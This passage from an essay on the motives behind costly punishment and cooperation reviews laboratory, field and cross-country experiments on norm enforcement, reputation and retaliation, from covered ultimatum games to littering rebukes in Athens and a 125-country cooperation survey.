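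Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people enjoy punishing, and they count anger and a desire for retribution as part of that enjoyment. The experiment doesn't distinguish these motives from a dislike of inequality or from following a norm that free riders deserve a fine. The experimenters could also see the fines, so players may have wanted to look principled.

*The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) hid rejections in a similar way. In each of eight rounds, a proposer offered either 5 points each or 8 for herself and 2 for the responder. The responder could reject only the unequal split. The 192 participants, in Bonn and Jerusalem, never played with the same partner twice. In the open version, proposers immediately learned the responder's decision. In the covered version, they learned only their total earnings, after the last round.

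Responders rejected an average of 22.5% of unequal offers in the covered version and 40.6% in the open one. In the covered version, a responder who rejected an unequal offer gave up 2 points to take 8 from the proposer. This can't have been an attempt to teach proposers anything, because they didn't learn of the rejections until it was too late to change their behaviour. Abbink and colleagues attributed the covered rejections to resistance to unfairness, which could mean anger at the offer or dislike of the unequal result.

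They explain the additional rejections in the open version as contributions to a *group reputation*. A responder can't gain from rejecting an offer himself, but he teaches the proposer that responders are tough, which benefits her later partners. Proposers did learn from rejections, with 44% switching to an equal split in the next round, compared with 11% after an acceptance. For a selfish proposer who doesn't mind risk, the two offers are equally good when 8(1 − *r*) = 5, where *r* is the chance of rejection, so responders have to reject 37.5% of unequal offers to make equal splits worthwhile.

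Responders might instead have rejected more offers in the open version to show proposers that they were angry. The timing counts against this, because the rejection rate in the open version fell from 40% in the first four rounds to 29% in the last four, and the versions hardly differed in the final two rounds. Showing anger is just as satisfying in the last round, whereas a reputation becomes less useful as the game nears its end. Responders could also have been getting used to unfair offers, although the rejection rate showed no clear decline in the covered version.

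Hiding punishment reduced it in the ultimatum game but not in the public goods game. Each study had only a few sessions of each version, and the difference in ultimatum game rejections was only borderline statistically significant. It is therefore unclear how much punishment in one-shot games aims to influence later behaviour, but both studies show that people still punish when it cannot have that effect.

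### Bargaining with a partner or upholding a norm

A person who will deal with a free rider again has a further reason to punish him. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues compared two evolutionary explanations of punishment in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (2012). One is that people punish to bargain for better treatment from a partner they want to keep, and the other is that they punish to maintain cooperative norms in their group. Both predict that people will punish defectors, so Krasnow and colleagues looked for cases where the predictions conflict.

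Bargaining and norm enforcement, as motives for punishing, predict different behavior after the punishment. If people punish to bargain, they should punish the defectors they plan to cooperate with later and walk away from the others. If they punish to enforce norms, they should both fine a defector and refuse to cooperate with him, so people who punish a defector should be *less* likely to cooperate with him afterwards.

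The explanations also differ on whether a partner's treatment of other people matters. Someone who punishes to enforce norms should punish a habitual cheat more readily, even if his earlier victims were strangers, whereas someone who punishes to bargain should care mainly about how he treats her.

Krasnow and colleagues tested these predictions with 93 students in one experiment and 119 in another. Each student played a trust game with four partners, who were really computer programs, after reading something about each partner's honesty. In the second experiment, the student could split 100 points equally or pass them all to the partner, which doubled them to 200. The partner then either returned 100 or kept 175 and returned 25. If the partner returned only 25, the student could give up 15 points to remove 165 of the partner's, leaving both with 10. Then they swapped roles. The partner always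 trusted the student, who decided whether to return a fair share.

Students punished 47% of defecting partners in the first experiment and 64% in the second. A partner's record of cheating others had no detectable effect on whether students punished him, although in the first experiment it made them less willing to trust him. After a defection, the odds that a student would later cooperate were 11 to 13 times as high if she had punished the partner as if she hadn't. For example, if 50% of the students who didn't punish later cooperated, about 92% of those who punished would have cooperated.

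The results match the bargaining predictions, but other explanations are possible. A student who believes strongly in cooperation might both punish defectors and repay trust, without any thought of bargaining. Money could also explain the link. A student who punished was even with her partner at 10 points each, whereas one who didn't was behind by 150 and could catch up by defecting when her turn came. Some students may have chosen to take revenge that way because it was cheaper. Letting only a random half of the students punish would help separate these explanations. If punishing is part of a plan to keep a partner, students who can't punish should cooperate less with defectors, but a general belief in cooperation should have the same effect in both halves.

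The norm prediction is also questionable, because a person might think that a defector who has paid a fine deserves a fresh start. She would then be following a norm if she punished the defector and cooperated with him afterwards.

Bargaining can't directly explain why people punish in secret or punish strangers they won't meet again. Defenders of the theory reply that people evolved when they could rarely be sure they wouldn't meet someone again, so they treat one-shot encounters as if they might be repeated. Fudenberg and Pathak argue that people should make this mistake less often when the target doesn't learn of the fine. Their players punished at least as much in that case as when the target did learn of it, which counts against the reply unless the habit is so automatic that it doesn't depend on whether the target finds out.

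### Nine strategies in six games

Claessens and colleagues tried to identify individuals' motives from their patterns of punishment. They recruited 2,010 people, sampled to represent the British and American populations, to play six one-shot games online. In each game, another player either took 20 pence from someone or did nothing, and the participant could pay 10 pence to fine that player 30 pence (10 pence in one game). Using the strategy method, participants decided in advance whether they would punish in each case, so each made 12 decisions, two per game.

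The table shows what the players had after a theft and then after a fine, and whether people with each of four motives would impose the fine. In the last game, the thief robs a third player, so the three amounts are for the participant, the thief and the victim.

| Game | Before fine | After fine | Deterrence | Revenge | Dislike of being behind | Equality for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thief stays poorer** | 50, 30 | 40, 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
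| **Thief draws level** | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Computer chooses theft** | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Fine of only 10 pence** | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Thief gets ahead** | 50, 70 | 40, 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Thief robs someone else** | 100, 90, 50 | 90, 60, 50 | No | No | No | Yes |

A person who dislikes being behind should fine the thief in only one game, the one in which the thief gets ahead of her. An egalitarian should also fine the thief who robs someone else, because the fine brings the three players' earnings closer together. The game in which the computer chooses separates deterrence from revenge as Claessens and colleagues define them. Deterring someone who had no choice is pointless, but a person may still want to hurt whoever gained at her expense.

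A competitive person should fine even someone who has taken nothing, as long as the fine takes more from him than it costs her. A norm enforcer should fine everyone who chooses to steal, whoever the victim is. The next table shows the share of participants whose 12 decisions all matched each strategy.

| Strategy | Share |
|---|---|
| **Never punish** | 43.4% |
| **Make everyone more equal** | 6.8% |
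| **Avoid being behind** | 6.4% |
| **Enforce a norm against harm** | 1.2% |
| **Deter** | 0.7% |
| **Take revenge** | 0.5% |
| **Improve one's relative position** | 0.2% |
| **Get ahead** | 0.1% |
| **Punish only people who did no harm** | 0% |
| **No exact match** | 40.6% |

Most of the punishers whom Claessens and colleagues could classify therefore seemed to care about inequality rather than changing anyone's behaviour. But requiring an exact match favours simple strategies. Someone who dislikes being behind has to fine only one person, whereas a norm enforcer has to pay for five fines and loses her classification if she skips one. Claessens and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for occasional slips. Never punishing was still the most common strategy, followed by egalitarian punishment, then enforcing a norm and trying to get ahead.

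The ranking also depends on which strategies the model includes. A fairly common pattern was to fine a thief only when the victim was someone else. When the researchers added this pattern to the model, the estimated share of egalitarians fell. They are unsure how to interpret the pattern, because the only game with an outside victim was also the one in which theft created the largest gap between thief and victim.

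Norms could also produce some of the apparently egalitarian choices. A participant may believe that stealing is worst when the thief ends up richer than the victim, and that only such thefts deserve a fine. She would punish in the same two games as someone who simply wants equal payoffs. But participants' own explanations give the classification some support. Those who said they were punishing to make payoffs more equal, or to enforce a norm, were more likely to show the matching pattern. People who said they wanted to deter others weren't clearly more likely to follow the deterrent pattern.

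The large share who never punished may have thought it a waste of money. Claessens and colleagues suggest that some may also avoid punishing because it often provokes retaliation or damages a person's reputation, even though neither could happen in these games. The study deliberately left out reputation, and its players never met again, so a fine couldn't deter anyone from harming the punisher a second time. Few people punished to deter here, but more might do so when they have to deal with the same person again, as in the game Krasnow and colleagues used.

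## Evidence from the field and from many countries

Many people will pay to fine a free rider in a laboratory game. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, argues that researchers draw two conclusions from such experiments and often fail to distinguish them. The narrow reading, as he calls it, is that the experiments only measure a motive, the willingness to pay to punish a cheat. The wide reading is that the same kind of punishment also sustains cooperation in real communities. Guala accepts the narrow reading but thinks the evidence from outside the laboratory counts against the wide one.

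### Punishment in small societies

If the wide reading is right, people outside laboratories should punish free riders even when doing so leaves them worse off. Guala found many sanctions in anthropologists' accounts of societies without police or courts, but few that left the punisher much worse off. People in these societies mock, gossip about and avoid those who break the rules. They sometimes kill one another, but mostly over sex, and such violence tends to split groups up.

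Polly Wiessner recorded 171 punishment episodes among foragers in Botswana. She found negative consequences for the punishers in 8% of them, including broken relationships and the loss of a group member whom the others had driven out. Only 2% of the episodes involved a physical confrontation, and none led to a serious injury. None of the episodes that ended badly for the punisher concerned sharing or economic free riding. Guala concludes that punishing involved almost no material loss.

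He also retells a story by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull about Mbuti hunters in central Congo, who set their nets in a line while the women drive animals towards them. A man named Cephu secretly put his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. On the way home, the hunters criticised him behind his back and the youngsters jeered at him. The whole camp then met to deal with him. The group punished Cephu together, so nobody had to face him alone. A hunter who saw this might cooperate because he feared that the men he cheated would exclude him, or because he couldn't bear being laughed at.

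Guala separates what a punisher loses in absolute terms from what he loses relative to those who leave the job to others. Suppose dealing with a thief takes ten hours of work in a band of ten. Someone who does it alone falls ten hours behind everyone else. If all ten share the work, each loses an hour and nobody falls behind, so it is much less puzzling that anyone punishes.

Defenders of the wide reading can reply that people seldom have to carry out a threat that works. If everyone expects cheats to suffer, few people will cheat, and an anthropologist will see hardly any punishment. This is a good reply to an argument that only counts punishments, but it is less effective against evidence about what happens after somebody shirks. The Hadza of East Africa, for example, told the anthropologist Frank Marlowe that they usually just move away from a lazy or stingy person.

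Warfare provides a better counterexample. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that Turkana herders in Kenya, who have no central authority, beat or fine men who desert a cattle raid, even though many of the raiders are not relatives or friends of one another. Mathew's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents third-party punishment as one explanation for cooperation in large groups, including among strangers who meet only briefly. The Turkana case shows that communities without a state can punish free riders severely. But the community imposes the penalties collectively, which fits Guala's view that real groups find ways to share the burden of punishing.

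When Guala wrote, nobody had run a *natural field experiment* on costly punishment, one in which people go about their usual business without knowing they are being studied. He expected punishment to be rarer outside the laboratory because its targets can take revenge. Revenge also undoes the benefits of fines in some laboratory games.

### Rebuking strangers in public

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, ran a field experiment in the main subway station in Athens. In front of passengers, actors either dropped litter or stood on the walking side of the escalator. The station is so busy that a passenger who spoke up could hardly expect to benefit from the violator's better behaviour in future.

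Passengers rebuked about 4% of the litterers and 19% of those who blocked the escalator. So some people punish strangers when they have little to gain, as they do in the laboratory, but most don't. Some of those who rebuked the escalator blockers may just have wanted to get past.

Rebukes this rare are unlikely to be the main reason people use bins. If a litterer has a 4% chance of being told off, a selfish person will carry her rubbish to the bin only if being told off would be at least 25 times as unpleasant as the walk. That may be true of some people, since a public scolding can be humiliating. Others presumably use the bin because they think they should, or because they'd be embarrassed if anyone saw them litter, even if nobody said anything.

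Researchers later repeated the littering test in Bern, Zurich and New York. People stepped in more often in the Swiss cities than in New York, and they preferred subtle disapproval to open confrontation. According to The Psychologist, they seldom intervened where it was already dirty. Litter on the ground suggests that others don't follow the rule, so this fits the laboratory finding that people punish less when cooperation is rare. But someone who cares only about cleanliness would also have less reason to intervene there, because one more cup makes little difference to a dirty platform.

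In *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach compared confronting a norm violator with refusing to help him. Strangers did both, but they confronted violators less when they could withhold help instead. In NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, Nikiforakis explains that withholding help seems preferable because direct punishment risks retaliation. But withholding help also takes less effort and is less embarrassing, so the preference doesn't establish that people feared retaliation.

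Strangers also didn't reward people who had confronted a violator. A passenger who speaks up in a station therefore has little reason to expect favours from onlookers, though she might still enjoy looking principled. In some laboratory games, however, players do place more trust in people who punish.

A further experiment at two railway stations in Cologne varied how bad the violation was. Actors dropped either a coffee cup or a coffee cup and a bag of rubbish, according to idw, a German research news service. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Littering Experiment Challenges Popular Theory on Bystander Intervention* reports that bystanders were equally likely to confront them in both cases. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, by contrast, players fined a free rider more the less he contributed. One possible explanation is that a worse violation makes bystanders angrier but also makes the violator seem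 more dangerous, and the two effects cancel out, which would mean that fear has a considerable influence on whether bystanders intervene.

The Athens results give less support to that idea. Passengers were about as likely to rebuke a tall violator as a short one, and a man as a woman. If they had mainly feared violence, they should have been more careful with tall men. However, passengers spoke up so rarely that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

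Fear of retaliation may matter more among people who know each other. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues collected 1,507 reports from 257 people over two weeks. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim themselves and if they had more power. The second finding fits fear of retaliation, which should make weaker people hold back. But the researchers didn't control who had power over whom. A manager may confront an employee because she has less to fear, or because correcting people is part of her job.

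### Names on a sign-up sheet

Field experiments on littering mostly show why people punish or keep quiet. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, instead tested whether reputation makes people cooperate. They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts by turning down customers' air conditioners when demand was very high. Customers who joined the programme accepted some discomfort for a benefit that everybody shared.

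The researchers put up sign-up sheets in shared areas, such as beside the mailboxes. Some sheets asked residents for their names and unit numbers, so neighbours could see who had joined. Others asked only for a code. Sign-ups were about three times as common on the named sheets, and this difference was more than four times the effect of a $25 payment the company had previously offered. Most residents didn't join with either kind of sheet.

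The tripling started from a low base, which helps explain why it looks large beside the modest average effect of observation in the studies that Bradley and colleagues combined. If 3% of people join anonymously, tripling that figure adds only 6 percentage points.

Conformity to what others do probably doesn't explain the difference, because residents could count the entries on either kind of sheet. Concern for reputation is the obvious explanation, and the effect was larger among people who had more reason to care what their neighbours thought. It was stronger in blocks of flats than in separate houses, and among owners than among renters, who tend to move sooner. Owners might want favours from their neighbours later, or they might dislike living for years among people who think them selfish. The experiment can't separate these two motives, strategic reputation building and social image.

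It doesn't fully rule out fear of retaliation either. A blackout hurts everyone in the building, so a neighbour who snubs a man for not joining is one of the people he let down. Knowable Magazine's *secrets of cooperation* describes a common view that people rely on direct reciprocity in very small groups, reputation in larger ones, and norms in groups too large for people to know one another's reputations. An apartment building can be small enough for direct reciprocity and reputation to operate together.

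### One decision in 125 countries

For evidence about cooperation between complete strangers, the largest source is the experiment that Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026) report in *Homo cooperans*. It covered 101,123 people in 125 countries as part of the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. An interviewer told each participant about an unknown partner from the same country and offered a choice between two amounts of money. The American version used these payoffs:

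| | Partner takes $70 | Partner takes $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **You take $70** | $70 each, and a $400 donation | $70 for you, $100 for your partner |
| **You take $100** | $100 for you, $70 for your partner | $100 each |

Taking $70 counts as cooperation. The donation went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. At the prices in the companion paper *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), $400 paid to offset about 14 tons of carbon dioxide, a little less than an average American causes in a year.

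Worldwide, 69% of people cooperated. The rate ranged from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in the most cooperative countries, and it was above half in 121 of the 125 countries. When interviewers asked people how many out of 100 others in their country would take the smaller amount, the average answer was 47. According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026), people underestimated cooperation in 124 countries. In Germany, 86% cooperated but people expected only 47.6% to do so.

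Expectations were a particularly important predictor of individual choices. People who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate, although the link was much stronger in Finland than in Egypt. People who were more altruistic, patient or willing to take risks also cooperated more often, as did people with more education. Age and gender made no difference on average.

The meaning of these results depends on how the researchers measured each motive. According to Andre and colleagues' replication instructions, interviewers measured altruism by asking how much of an unexpected $1,600 a person would donate to a good cause, and norms by asking whether people in the country should try to fight global warming. Participants who said yes to the second question cooperated more, but that question measures a person's own view of what people should do, not her view of what others approve of.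 This makes it closer to a personal norm than to a normative belief. The question also doesn't cover whether someone in the experiment should give up $30.

### What could explain the 69%

The experiment almost completely removed the possibility of retaliation by the partner. The two people chose without knowing each other's decision, never learned who the other was and didn't meet afterwards. Taking $100 also didn't reduce the partner's payment, so the partner had no financial loss to avenge.

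Participants in the survey still had an audience, because an interviewer heard every answer by telephone or face to face. They could also win the interviewer's good opinion at almost no cost. In the 114 countries where the money was real, the researchers drew one country at random and then paid 10% of its participants, so each decision had about one chance in 1,140 of counting. Cooperating therefore cost an average of $30/1,140, or less than 3 cents, though participants may not have thought about it this way. In the other 11 countries the question was hypothetical, so cooperating cost nothing.

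Some evidence suggests that people weren't answering only to be polite. Nearly a third told the interviewer they would take the $100. Countries with higher cooperation rates also have higher rates of blood donation and COVID-19 vaccination, though better health services could explain part of that. Letting participants enter their choice privately would show how much the interviewer affected their answers.

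About a fifth of the people in the raw data aren't among the 101,123. Taking part was voluntary, and those who declined may have been less cooperative. The survey weights adjust for characteristics such as age and education but can't fully correct for differences in willingness to cooperate. Even if all of the missing people would have taken the $100, the share who said they would give up money would fall only to roughly 54%.

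Using a climate charity makes these results harder to compare with those of other games. Two players who cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma both end up richer, but here both end up $30 poorer, and most of the benefit goes to people they will never meet. Someone who helps her neighbours but distrusts climate charities has no reason to take the $70. A low cooperation rate in a country could therefore reflect doubts about the cause as well as unwillingness to cooperate.

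*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano and colleagues, 2021) reports results from a more ordinary game, an online prisoner's dilemma in which the partner received the benefit. Average cooperation was 42% in Australia and 45% in Canada, whereas 86% of people in Australia and New Zealand cooperated in the climate experiment. The cause supported, the interviewer and the stakes all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Countries that were more cooperative in one experiment tended to be more cooperative in the other, but the relationship was weak, with differences in one measure accounting for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

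Beliefs raise a different problem. In a standard public goods game, a contribution helps the group whatever the others do. In the climate experiment, a person's sacrifice achieves nothing unless her partner makes it too. Suppose the $400 donation is worth *V* dollars to her and she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p*. If she cares only about her own money and the donation, she should cooperate when

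*pV* ≥ 30.

If she expects 47% of people to cooperate, she will cooperate only if the donation is worth at least $64 to her. If she expects 69%, the threshold falls to $43. Her choice depends on her beliefs about others even though she has no wish to conform, return a kindness or avoid being a sucker. Even a strong link between beliefs and cooperation is therefore weak evidence of norm conformity in this experiment.

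The direction of the link is also uncertain. Interviewers asked about other people after the participant had chosen, so her stated belief may be an excuse for her choice, as with Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, countries whose average expectation was one standard deviation higher had cooperation rates 0.57 standard deviations higher, but Andre and colleagues point out that people probably also expect more cooperation where they have experienced more of it.

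One part of the study avoids this difficulty because the researchers told a randomly chosen half of participants, before the decision, that most of the world's population considers climate change a serious problem. This raised expectations and cooperation, though *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, 2026) describes the increase in cooperation as modest.

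Random assignment shows that the message caused the increase, but not how. It may have led people to expect more cooperation from their partners, which raises *p*. It may have convinced some of them that climate change is serious, which raises *V*. Others may have inferred that most people, or the interviewer, would approve of cooperating. To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers could tell people how many others had cooperated in the same game, without mentioning anyone's views on climate change.

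### What people say they would do

Another way to study reputation is to ask people how much an audience would matter to them. Deutchman and Yang (2026) did this with 535 people online in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*. They randomly assigned each person to one kind of norm: convention, fairness, harm, generosity or purity. Each person then judged eight behaviours of that kind, four that people should do and four that they should avoid.

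Participants rated how important each norm was, how far they would follow it for its own sake, and whether concern for their reputation would change what they intended to do. Deutchman and Yang treat the answers as signs of how far people have internalised a norm. Norms against harm generally appeared to be the most internalised and conventional norms the least. This suggests that hiding people's choices should weaken their conventional politeness more than their reluctance to hurt someone. Cooperation is hard to place on this scale because it can involve fairness, generosity or harm, depending on the game.

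Deutchman and Yang's measure of reputational concern mixes it with norm conformity. They planned to use four questions, but the answers weren't consistent with one another, so they dropped two. One of the remaining questions is about behaving in public, and the other is about behaviour that is common. A person who wants to do what others do could score high on the second without caring who sees her.

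People's stated intentions may differ from their behaviour because they do not know how they would react to a real audience or do not want to admit it. It is more embarrassing to say that one would be more willing to hurt somebody if nobody were looking than to say that one would dress more carefully if others were. This reluctance could explain some of the difference between answers about harm and answers about convention. Researchers could test this by asking people how much an audience would affect them and then randomly making their choices public or private.

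### Realism and control

These studies differ in how much the researchers controlled and in how closely the situation resembled ordinary life.

| Evidence | What the researchers varied | Did people know about the study? | What people stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropologists' records** | Nothing | Often | Their place in the community |
| **Staged littering** | The violation and, in some cases, the chance to withhold help | No | Time, or peace and quiet after a rebuke |
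| **Blackout programme** | Whether neighbours could see names | No | Comfort, or neighbours' good opinion |
| **Diary study** | Nothing | Yes | Real relationships |
| **125-country experiment** | A message about other people's concern | Yes | $30, with a small chance of payment |
| **Survey on norms** | The type of norm | Yes | Nothing |

The blackout experiment combines random assignment with a real decision, so it is the best evidence here that being identifiable makes people cooperate. However, it covers only one programme in one part of California. The climate experiment covers most of the world but gives much weaker evidence about motives. The staged violations show how people react to a litterer, but not whether those reactions stop anyone from littering.

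None of these studies randomly varies how much retaliation a potential free rider has to fear. An experimenter could do so by placing actors who object to littering on some station platforms but not on others, and counting the litter left by passengers who had seen them object. A third set of platforms could have a sign saying that most passengers disapprove of littering. If the actors reduced litter much more than the sign did, the threat of confrontation would probably explain part of the reduction.
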